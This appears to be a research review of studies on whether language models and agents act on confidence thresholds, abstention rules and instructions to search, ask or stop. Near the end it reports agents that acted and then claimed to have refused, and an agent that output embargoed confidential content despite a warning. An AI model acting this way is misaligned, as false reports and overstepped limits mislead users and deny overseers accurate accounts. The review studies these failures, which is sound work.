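In January 2026, Wang and colleagues found that models responded much less to the stakes. Their test, RiskEval, described earlier, used penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The best threshold is the penalty divided by one plus the penalty, so these penalties correspond to thresholds from 9% to 99%. As the penalty rose, an obedient model would have gone from answering almost everything to answering only when it was nearly certain. The ten models kept answering almost everything on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

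At low penalties the models' decisions looked sensible, because answering was usually the best choice given the confidence they stated. From a penalty of 10 upwards, the share of decisions that matched their stated confidence fell sharply, averaging between 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the 62% is not a sign of good judgement, because a model that is wrongly certain of its answers can answer every question and still match its stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 85% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 0.73.

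Wang and colleagues added the line "Use this confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain", in case the models had not understood what their confidence was for. This made almost no difference to how often the models abstained.

The researchers then applied the best threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. The table shows average scores for penalties of 10 and above, scaled by the size of the penalty. Abstaining every time would score 0.

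| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |

Obeying the rule perfectly would have raised all ten models' scores and prevented most of their losses, which means their stated confidence contained information they didn't use when deciding whether to answer. But no model would have scored above 0, because the stated confidence was itself too high.

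It isn't clear why these models reacted so much less than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that RiskEval varied the penalty for errors, whereas Kalai and colleagues stated the confidence threshold directly. But they also tried penalties in a small comparison and got similar results. Most of the RiskEval models are smaller or faster versions, which may be worse at adjusting to such instructions. The type of question may matter too. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions when it had no rule, yet it mostly answered the exam questions even when the penalty for an error was 10 points or more. It may have learned to say "I don't know" about obscure facts and to attempt anything that looks like an exam.

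### Rewards for abstaining

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. According to Moon's summary, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but still did not always make the choices that would have earned the most points. The models chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be doing all of this at once.

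*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that required the model to state its confidence and gave it a list of payoffs and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main comparison, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is above 0.4 when p is above 70%. The prompt therefore implied a 70% threshold without stating it.

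Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess. This shows whether the model declined questions it would have got wrong, or just declined more questions overall. The results below are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects.

| Method | Questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
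|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence, same coverage | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |

The I-CALM prompt had a large effect, and the model mostly declined the right questions. But under the prompt's scoring rule, it still earned less than it would have by declining every question. About 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, so each answer earned an average of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 points for declining. Over all questions it averaged about 0.34 points, compared with about −0.05 for the answers it gave without instructions. GPT-5 mini did slightly better with a simple cut-off on stated confidence than with the I-CALM prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the I-CALM prompt was better at separating right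 answers from wrong ones.

When simply asked to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. The request set no threshold, so each model had to judge what counted as uncertain.

Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining influenced the models more than anything else in the prompt, and far more than the penalty for errors. A model that calculated expected scores would respond to both. With a penalty of 1, raising the reward from 0 to 0.4 moves the best confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 70%. Raising the penalty to 3 then moves it to 85%. In Moon's reading, whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than the size of the reward.

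### Naming the reply "I abstain"

Moon, an independent researcher, designed an experiment to separate the effect of giving models the option to abstain from the effect of the confidence threshold. The main models were OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, each at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. The questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA.

The rules used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, for example "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by the reward for abstaining. For 500 questions, Moon gave the models each rule with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions the models declined. The named models are the released versions, and the last three are larger models Moon tested for comparison.

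| Model | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | Extra line, no rule | Extra line, 50% | Extra line, 75% | Extra line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
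| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The first row shows that the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold, but with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a model following the rule should abstain more as the threshold rises.

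With the extra line, adding a rule with a 50% threshold raised average abstention from 54% to 93%. Any mention of abstaining seems to have made the models more likely to abstain, whatever the threshold.

The extra line names a way to decline and also forbids a longer reply. Two other prompts help separate these effects. When Moon kept the 75% rule and asked for only a few words, the models declined 9% of the questions. When the prompt gave no threshold and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they declined 55%. So the extra line probably had its effect mostly by naming a way to decline.

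Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but that can't explain why it fell without the line. It also doesn't apply to the larger models in the table. With the line, Phi-4 declined only 38% of the questions at the 50% threshold and 3 points more at the 90% threshold.

With the line, the 12 checkpoints answered between 7% and 9% of the questions at each threshold, and between 81% and 84% of those answers were right. This behaviour is reasonable for a threshold of about 80%, but it loses points at 90% and is far too cautious at 50%. If software had applied a cut-off to a recalibrated score, the checkpoints would have answered 46% of the same questions at the 50% threshold, with 71% of the answers right.

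### Reversed decisions

If a model's beliefs stay fixed, it should never switch from abstaining to answering when the threshold rises. Moon gave the checkpoints the original rule at five thresholds from 50% to 99% and counted the questions on which they made this switch.

They did so on 13.5% of questions on average. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints had the highest rates, at 30% to 40%. The OLMo 2 checkpoints had rates of only 1.4% to 2.5%, but they declined just 3% to 5% of the questions at the 75% threshold, which left few opportunities for them to contradict themselves.

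A reversal doesn't prove that the model ignored the rule, since the threshold may have changed its beliefs, or a close decision might have flipped arbitrarily. With the extra line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, but the models then declined to answer nearly every question.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

Models might fail to follow a threshold because they misjudge how likely their answers are to be correct. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. The prompt included a question, the model's own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct (70%, for example), and the threshold rule. To choose between giving the answer and abstaining, the model only had to compare the stated probability with the threshold.

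Moon measured whether models changed their decision when the threshold required it. When the stated chance is 60% to 85%, a model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. Moon calculated how much the probability of giving the answer fell from the 50% threshold to the 90% one, then subtracted the fall in cases where the right decision stays the same, such as a stated chance of 20% or 95%. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

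The models failed in different ways:

- OLMo 3 7B moved in the right direction but too little. It switched from abstaining to answering at a stated chance of about 55% under the 50% threshold, 64% under the 75% threshold and 68% under the 90% threshold.
- Tulu 3 8B was more likely than not to give the answer even when the prompt put its chance at 20% and the threshold at 90%.
- OLMo 2 7B barely reacted to the stated chance at all.

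The low average may exaggerate the problem, because a model that switches at exactly the right points, but gradually, would score far below 1. Moon calculates a score of 0.22 for one such model and 0.05 for a more gradual one. The responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on the model's own assessment of the answer as on the number in the prompt, so their scores don't measure the comparison alone.

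The models did better when Moon removed the question and the answer and described the situation in general terms. Their average rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3 8B's rose from 0.05 to 0.48. Tulu could apply the rule fairly well to an imaginary quiz question but not to a real one. Wu and colleagues also found that models choose better when the decision is presented on its own.

Even models that can make the comparison don't necessarily use it. On real questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but Moon tested each on only 20. When they had to judge their own chances, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made them abstain only about 3 points more often, even with the extra line.

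### Why a high abstention rate does not show compliance

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and an 80% chance on each of another 50. At a 75% threshold, it should decline the first 50 and answer the rest. Now suppose the model has learned to decline questions that look hard, and declines those first 50 whatever the prompt says. A developer who tests it only at 75% will see perfect compliance, even though the model is ignoring the threshold.

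At a 50% threshold, the same model skips 50 questions with an expected gain of 0.2 points each, or 10 points in total. At 90%, it answers 50 questions with an expected loss of 1 point each, or 50 points in total. Its abstention rate is 50% in all three cases, so only a comparison between thresholds reveals the problem.

A model can also score well at a single threshold without following the rule. OLMo 2 32B scored +0.33 at the 75% threshold under the original rule, well above the score for always abstaining, but it declined 40% of the questions at the 50% threshold, 36% at 75% and 37% at 90%. Its usual level of caution happened to suit the 75% rule. Conversely, a model that follows the threshold faithfully will lose points if it badly overestimates its chances of being right.

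Moon therefore recommends reporting a model's abstention rate together with its responsiveness and a comparison with a simpler signal at the same coverage.

### How far the results apply

The weakest part of Moon's evidence is the comparison between the models' abstentions and a simpler signal. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" as the signal. Under the original rule, the models declined about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have if they had abstained based on this signal. But the figure ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, depending on the checkpoint. When Moon instead used the model's assessment, made before answering, of whether it knew the answer, the average changed to 6 fewer, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. So the experiment doesn't settle whether the models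 choose which questions to decline better or worse than they would by following their self-assessments.

Grading the replies is part of the difficulty. Moon used a language model to classify each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. Its grades matched 97% of the labels that people and a second model had given to 240 randomly chosen replies. A simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" matched 84% and missed the vaguer abstentions described earlier. Using this program instead changed some comparisons with self-assessments and stated confidence, but not the main findings. All 12 checkpoints still scored lower at the 75% threshold than always abstaining would have, abstention did not rise with the threshold once the extra line was there, and decisions barely followed the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability.

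Model size is a bigger limitation. The main models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and the largest has 32 billion, which is small by current standards. In three model families, the larger version responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. For OLMo 2, the score rose from 0.01 at 7 billion parameters to 0.25 at 32 billion. On 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, none of the four released models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, whereas the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally did. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older large model, also abstained more as the threshold rose, but it already declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

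Reasoning before answering might also help, but the evidence is thin. Moon tried OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning version, on 100 questions. It abstained on 35% of them at the 75% threshold and 38% at the 90% threshold, a difference easily explained by chance. About a fifth of its replies hit the length limit before it finished reasoning.

Moon's results therefore don't show that current frontier models ignore thresholds. The best evidence about large models is the test by Kalai and colleagues, which covers four models, one set of short factual questions and mainly one wording of the rule. The number in the prompt did influence the models, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" would have.

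## Do agents that work over many steps act on instructions about confidence?

Agents that work over many steps follow instructions about confidence only loosely. Coding agents told to be well calibrated still overestimated their chances of success, and models told to search when unsure often answered without searching. In the clearest success, models that had to classify a question as predictable or unpredictable before acting made far fewer forecasts about things nobody could know. The newest models tested date from 2026, but many are older.

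### From one decision to many

A model answering a quiz question only has to decide whether to answer or decline. An agent also has to decide whether to take on a task, search for information, check its work, ask the user, carry on or stop. These decisions depend on different probabilities. For example, whether to start a task depends on the chance of finishing all of it, while whether to delete a file depends on the chance that the user meant that file.

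Small risks also add up over many steps. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, and the agent never catches a mistake. The task then has about a 36% chance of success (0.95^20). The agent could be perfectly calibrated about every step, obey a rule to stop whenever its confidence falls below 90%, and still fail almost two tasks in three, because its confidence in each step would stay at 95%. In practice, agents catch some mistakes through tests and error messages, but a mistake they miss can also mislead them in later steps.

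It also matters when an agent reports a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Several models cancelled the flight first and only then found a problem with the new booking. Admitting the problem at that point is honest, but it doesn't restore the original reservation.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

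In one experiment, Kaddour and colleagues found that three models overestimated how often their patches worked. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average when 35% of its patches worked, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when 22% did, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% did.

The researchers also had reviewing agents judge the work while it was in progress. The table shows these agents' average estimates of success at three points in the run.

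| Model | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

The agents' estimates fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop is little evidence that the agents were noticing trouble. A developer who told the Claude agent to stop whenever its estimate dropped below 30% would have stopped many runs that would have succeeded, as well as ones that would have failed. Gemini's estimates did become somewhat better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

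In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked for an estimate of success after every call. They wrote in the system prompt that it was "essential that you are well-calibrated about your own abilities" and that the test was about the accuracy of the estimates, not success at the repairs.

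All ten models overestimated their chances of success despite the advice. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Every run included the advice, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little, but it was far from enough to prevent overconfidence.

In a simpler test by the same researchers, models predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success would lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model was still overconfident on average, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

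### Choosing which jobs to accept

An overconfident agent might still make good decisions if it learned from its failures. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, which means accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the contracts it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

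The prompt told the model to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed" and said that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. The model also saw the results of its earlier contracts.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and began to make money. It had become more selective, which raises profit for any model with some ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones, but it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot, though all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average. The experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the feedback.

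The models' decisions did fit their stated confidence. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues identified the cut-off in stated confidence that best explained a model's choices, and these cut-offs predicted nearly all of the choices. They conclude that the models acted roughly rationally on confidence estimates that were too high.

The contract test's result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models kept answering when their stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. But the contract test was more lenient. Its reward and penalty never changed, and the researchers fitted the cut-off to each model's behaviour, so a model could pass with any stable cut-off. Wang and colleagues required the cut-off to change with the penalty in the prompt. The contract prompt also asked for the likelihood and the decision in a single line, which probably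 made them easier to keep consistent.

### Bets and searches

Models' stated confidence often doesn't match their behaviour when researchers measure the two in separate conversations. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*.

In one experiment, the models forecast real events and then bet on them. They had $100 and saw the market's probability for each event. If the market's probability is 50%, a model that puts the event at 70% should bet that it will happen, and a model that puts it at 30% should bet against it. Most of the models bet on the correct side when the event was the toss of a fair coin, which shows that they understood the task.

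On the real questions, no model bet on the side implied by its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than with them, even though the prompt emphasized the instruction to bet in line with their beliefs. Some bets went against forecasts the models had made with high confidence. The models mostly chose the same sides again when the researchers changed the formula for valuing the winnings, so the inconsistent bets were not random slips.

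The second experiment tested an instruction that resembles what developers write for agents. The models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that, according to the prompt, gave reliably correct answers. The prompt continued: "Use this tool only if you are unsure of your answer." Pal and colleagues measured only how consistently models searched more often when their confidence was lower, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect consistency), without requiring any particular level of confidence.

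Most models had moderately positive scores, but Mistral Small scored about zero when the researchers used its stated confidence. Some models declined to search even when their confidence was close to zero. Better-calibrated models didn't reliably behave more consistently, although seven models are too few to be sure.

Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measures may all fail to capture the belief a model acts on, and that the model may not have a stable belief. Either way, a confidence score that a developer collects on a test set poorly predicts when the agent will search.

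*Nudgeability* (2026) found similar behaviour in reasoning models. The models could hand a problem to a free tool that was always right, yet they answered between 19% and 96% of problems themselves, depending mostly on the set of questions. They typically used the tool only about 6 percentage points more often on problems they would otherwise have failed than on other problems. Inserting a sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning changed how often it used the tool, but the extra use wasn't directed towards the problems it would have failed. Advice that lowers every confidence estimate by the same amount has the same weakness.

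Models can also ask for too much help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports cases where models sought help even though doing so was certain to lose them points. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) therefore scores two errors separately: failing to search when information is missing, and searching when the model already knows the answer. An instruction to search more would reduce the first error and probably increase the second.

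An agent can search and still miss a reason for doubt. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers placed one misleading page at the top of the search results. Accuracy dropped sharply for all six models, but their stated confidence stayed high. The models didn't search significantly more when their sources disagreed, even though they had plenty of tool calls left.

One encouraging result comes from a pilot experiment, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), in which models bet a made-up currency on their answers and saw a running score in the prompt. Answers backed by bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those backed by small bets were much less reliable. The size of a bet can therefore indicate a model's confidence, at least when the model reports its confidence by betting.

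### Forecasts from fabricated evidence

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) studied questions where the right action is to say that nobody can know. Twelve models played an analyst whose client wanted to know whether a stock would be higher ten trading days later. There were 40 cases, all later than the models' training data, and the price rose in half of them. Each model could give a probability, search the web or tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable.

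Given only the question, the models made a forecast 6.5% of the time. Adding the current price and an earlier one to the prompt raised this to 14.8%, and adding a full panel of technical indicators raised it to 54.0%. Their stated confidence hardly changed. The probabilities they gave were on average 4.7 points from 50% with the question alone and 7.7 points with the full panel.

Aggarwal counted every forecast as an error, even one of 52%, so these figures can make the harm look larger than it was. The rate with the full panel was 7.5% if only forecasts at least 15 percentage points from 50% are counted. Most of the extra forecasts were closer to 50% than that, and hearing "52%" would not mislead a client much. Still, the forecasts had no value, since their Brier score was 0.281, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

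Perhaps the indicators contained information that justified a forecast. To test this, Aggarwal used 24 other market events and replaced real figures with the same asset's figures from an earlier date. The models had no way to detect the change.

| Panel in the prompt | Share of cases with a forecast |
|---|---|
| Short panel, real figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel, technical indicators from another date | 38.3% |
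| Full panel, all figures from another date | 36.8% |

The full panel had the same effect whether its figures were true or false, so useful information can't explain the rise. The effect depended on how much evidence there appeared to be. In a related test with seven models, the share of forecasts rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the test with false figures, the three Claude models accounted for almost all of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 gave forecasts in 4% of cases with the short panel, 63% with the full one and 71% with false indicators. Four models never gave a forecast, though the software couldn't read most of one model's replies. Three others gave forecasts nearly every time. These patterns didn't hold across subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave forecasts in 46% of cases with the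 full real panel, but in none of the cases in another set about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 13% to 86%.

The models could read the panels well. When the panel could settle the question, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, they almost always answered and were right 99.9% of the time.

Aggarwal then added a paragraph telling the models to decide, before acting, whether anyone could know the answer. With the full panel, this cut the share of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on answerable questions. An instruction of the same length that told the models to be thorough and diligent cut the share only to 47.6%, and made some models give more forecasts. Those models may have taken diligence to mean using the data in front of them.

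The models classified 90% of the full-panel questions as unpredictable. After choosing that label, they almost never gave a forecast (0.4% of the time overall and 0.9% with the full panel). Nearly all of the remaining 10.2% therefore came from cases where the model had chosen a different label. In effect, the label determined whether the model gave a forecast, so the method depends on the models classifying questions correctly.

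It is less certain that the classification step itself caused the difference. The paragraph that asked for the classification also reminded the models that a question might be unknowable, which the instruction to be diligent did not do. In early trials, Aggarwal found that a remark such as "50 = coin flip", or an option labelled as unknowable, was enough to suppress the effect. A fairer comparison would give the same reminder as plain advice, without asking the models to classify the question.

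Aggarwal also trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The trained model gave no forecasts on the original 40 questions. But when the reply format left no room for reasoning, it often called the search tool, which could not help, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell to between 46% and 78% across repeated training runs.

### Asking the user and stopping

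Asking a question is often the best response to an unclear request, but until recently most models rarely asked one. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the average score for asking clarifying questions was 24%, and 12 older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. An older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but almost any addition to the prompt, even a request to act as a helpful assistant, lowered its score. A developer could therefore make an agent ask less by adding an instruction that has nothing to do with confidence.

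Telling models to ask when a request is unclear has had mixed results. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers turned to training instead. One problem with the instruction is that it covers when to ask but not what to ask.

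In *LHAW* (2026), agents working on long tasks with missing details could question a simulated user, and a judging model then looked for faults in their questions. In runs where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones 38% of the time, while the Gemini models asked too few 31% of the time. Across all models, agents asked too few questions in 26% of runs overall and in 48% of runs on failed tasks. Even with a user willing to help, the agents did worse than they had with complete instructions.

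A better rule might be to ask only when the answer would change what the agent does. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this principle in a system that asks a question only if the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the agent's next use of its tools. An agent told only to "ask if you are unsure" may ask about details that don't matter or that the user doesn't know.

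Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether agents stop when they should. They gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task. The other is almost identical but contains a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero.

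Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 81% of the tasks they should have done and 59% of those they should have stopped. The study compares models, not prompts, so it doesn't show how much an instruction to stop would help. But it shows several kinds of failure that such an instruction would have to prevent.

| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs |
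|---|---|
| Held back and said so, or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| Went ahead and gave no warning | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The last kind is rare but the most dangerous, because the user believes nothing has happened. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs where it could change something and should have stopped.

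In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after receiving the warning sign in a tool's output. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. Telling an agent to "stop if you find a problem" would do little if the agent reads about the problem and doesn't treat it as a reason to stop.

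The models were also no more careful when the stakes were higher. They correctly held back in 59% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of tasks that only asked for information. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were worse at it, even though they were better at ordinary tasks.

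### Advice compared with required steps

Pal and colleagues directly compared advice with a required step, but only in three small open models. After a model answered a question, the user told it the answer was wrong. A consistent model would defend answers it was confident in and reconsider the others. The researchers tried three additions to the system prompt and measured how much each changed the model's consistency, on a scale from −1 to 1. They estimated confidence in two ways, by asking the same question repeatedly and by using the model's internal probabilities.

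| Addition to the prompt | Change, using repeated answers | Change, using internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| State confidence as a percentage after answering | +0.19 | +0.01 |
| Answer briefly, without step-by-step reasoning | +0.10 | +0.02 |

The required percentage did better than the advice on one measure and worse on the other. The request for brevity doesn't mention confidence, yet on the first measure it produced half as much improvement as the required percentage and most of the improvement that the advice did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing the form of the reply. These results are much weaker evidence for required steps than Aggarwal's result is.

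Requiring a reasoning step can even make models worse at recognizing questions they can't answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested seven models on questions with no determinable answer, such as forecasts about events with no track record. When asked directly, the models correctly said about three quarters of the time that the answer couldn't be determined. Telling them to reason step by step lowered this rate by an estimated 17 percentage points, although some models barely changed and the two weakest did no worse or even improved.

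The difference may lie in what the model has to do in the step. Aggarwal's models had to decide whether the question could be answered, and the right action followed from that. General reasoning doesn't require a model to consider whether a question can be answered, and may instead give it material to build an answer from.

Looking for bugs also bears directly on the decision, in this case whether to accept a patch. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points compared with an ordinary review. The share of failing patches that reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For one small patch that failed, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs estimated 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

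This extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple correction to the ordinary estimates gave better calibration.

The benefit also depends on whether the agent can find the bugs. *PROBE* (2026) asked coding agents to audit whole software projects, and they found under 1% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. With software designed to guide the search, the best of ten models found 20.8%. Checking a single patch is a much narrower job, so these rates don't apply to it directly. But an agent can fully follow an instruction to look for bugs and still find too few to justify its confidence in the code.

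## Why does a written instruction not guarantee the behaviour?

A written instruction can't guarantee the behaviour because a prompt only makes some replies more likely than others, and nothing checks that the reply follows the instruction. Experiments also point to more specific causes. Models apply their own cut-offs for abstaining, post-training leaves them more overconfident, they rate an answer higher when the conversation presents it as their own, and an instruction has less influence in a prompt that contains many others. It is also plausible, but unproven, that a model has no single level of confidence for a rule to refer to, and that instructions compete for the model's attention. Stating a threshold still changes what models do.

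### A prompt only shifts probabilities

At each step of a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and picks one. The instruction, the question and any earlier messages all feed into the same calculation.

Adding the rule "answer only if you are 75% sure" to a prompt changes the probability of "I don't know" and of each possible answer. Whether that change amounts to a comparison with 75% depends on what the model learned in training, whereas software written to compare a score with 0.75 does so every time and acts on the result. If the model answers at 60% confidence, there is no error message, and the reply looks like any other.

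Models can also fail to follow instructions that have nothing to do with confidence. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, finds that stating priorities explicitly can make behaviour more consistent. But it also cites studies in which models broke constraints they were explicitly told to follow, or followed low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones.

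### Forming confidence and applying a threshold

To obey a threshold rule, a model has to form a level of confidence and then compare it with the stated number. Kumaran and colleagues studied these two stages separately in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. The prompts asked for a single number, which left little or no room for written reasoning.

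In the first phase, the models had to answer every question, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen option and corrected it using results from 1,000 other questions. Measuring confidence before the models could abstain matters because a later measurement might reflect the decision to abstain.

The second phase added an option to abstain. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, along with the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry". This advice set no threshold for abstaining, and the models differed greatly in how they applied it.

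| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Questions declined after the advice | Confidence at which it declined half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 66% | 44% | 68% |

In effect, each model applied its own threshold. Gemma, the least accurate of the four, declined the fewest questions, while DeepSeek, the most accurate, declined the most. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of questions.

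GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions far better than any other factor tested, including the difficulty of the question and how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. It abstained on more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers inside a model as it processes text. This technique can also correct stated confidence. To find the pattern, they compared Gemma's internal state on 25 questions it answered confidently with its state on 25 it answered hesitantly. All 50 answers were right, so the pattern would not simply reflect correctness.

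They then added or subtracted this pattern while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% without steering. The prompt was the same throughout, so one sentence of advice can produce very different behaviour depending on an internal signal that the sentence doesn't determine.

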